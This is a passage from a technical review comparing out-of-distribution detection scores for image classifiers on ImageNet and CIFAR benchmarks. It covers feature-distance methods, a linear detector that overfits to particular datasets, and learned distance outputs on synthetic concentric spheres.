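$$S(x)=\log\frac{\min_c d_c(x)}{\operatorname{Var}_c d_c(x)}.$$

They compared it with other scores on 11 ImageNet encoders and six CIFAR-100 networks.

| Score | ImageNet: AUROC | ImageNet: FPR95 | CIFAR-100: AUROC |
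|---|---|---|---|
| VarRatio | 89.08% | 41.83% | 80.74% |
| Mahalanobis, length 1 | 87.34% | 46.22% | 79.28% |
| Nearest neighbours | 84.21% | 57.42% | 79.37% |
| Softmax confidence | 82.01% | 61.47% | 75.99% |

These averages include much weaker results on out-of-domain images that resemble the training classes. Liu and colleagues also describe such images as the difficult case for feature distances. On the hardest ImageNet test set, MahaVar had an AUROC of 73.02% and accepted 75.87% of the out-of-domain images.

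Lee and Kang also show that a detector fitted to out-of-domain examples can easily look better than it is. They trained a linear detector on ImageNet features to separate valid images from out-of-domain ones. Its AUROC was 98.91% on new images from the same out-of-domain datasets, but 91.65% on a dataset left out of training. For CIFAR-100 the figures were 94.51% and 74.70%, and the second is worse than VarRatio's, which uses no out-of-domain examples. The detector had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. Ray's scores on house numbers are open to the same objection.

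### Feature distance against a trained distance output

None of these benchmark studies includes a network trained to output distances. Müller and Hein, Kim and Yoon, and Lee and Kang compared feature distances with other scores that use an already trained classifier. Chetan and Kwatra compared the Distance Learner with softmax classifiers, but only on synthetic data.

Distance measured in a network's features does better in an indirect comparison. With CIFAR-10 as the in-domain data, Kim and Yoon report an AUROC of 91.81% for nearest neighbours in feature space, averaged over six out-of-domain datasets. The learned distance in Distance Marching had an average AUROC of 79% over three datasets. Both averages include house numbers and textures, but the other datasets differ, and Distance Marching did not use the class labels.

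The concentric spheres would allow a direct comparison, since one could check both the feature distances from the Standard Classifier's last hidden layer and the Distance Learner's predictions against the exact formula. For the 50-dimensional spheres in $\mathbb{R}^{500}$, movement in the 449 directions perpendicular to the spheres' subspace gives no information about the class. A classifier does not need to represent these directions, and training it on off-manifold points labelled only by class would encourage it to ignore them. The Distance Learner does need to represent them, because its target distances increase as a point moves away from the subspace.
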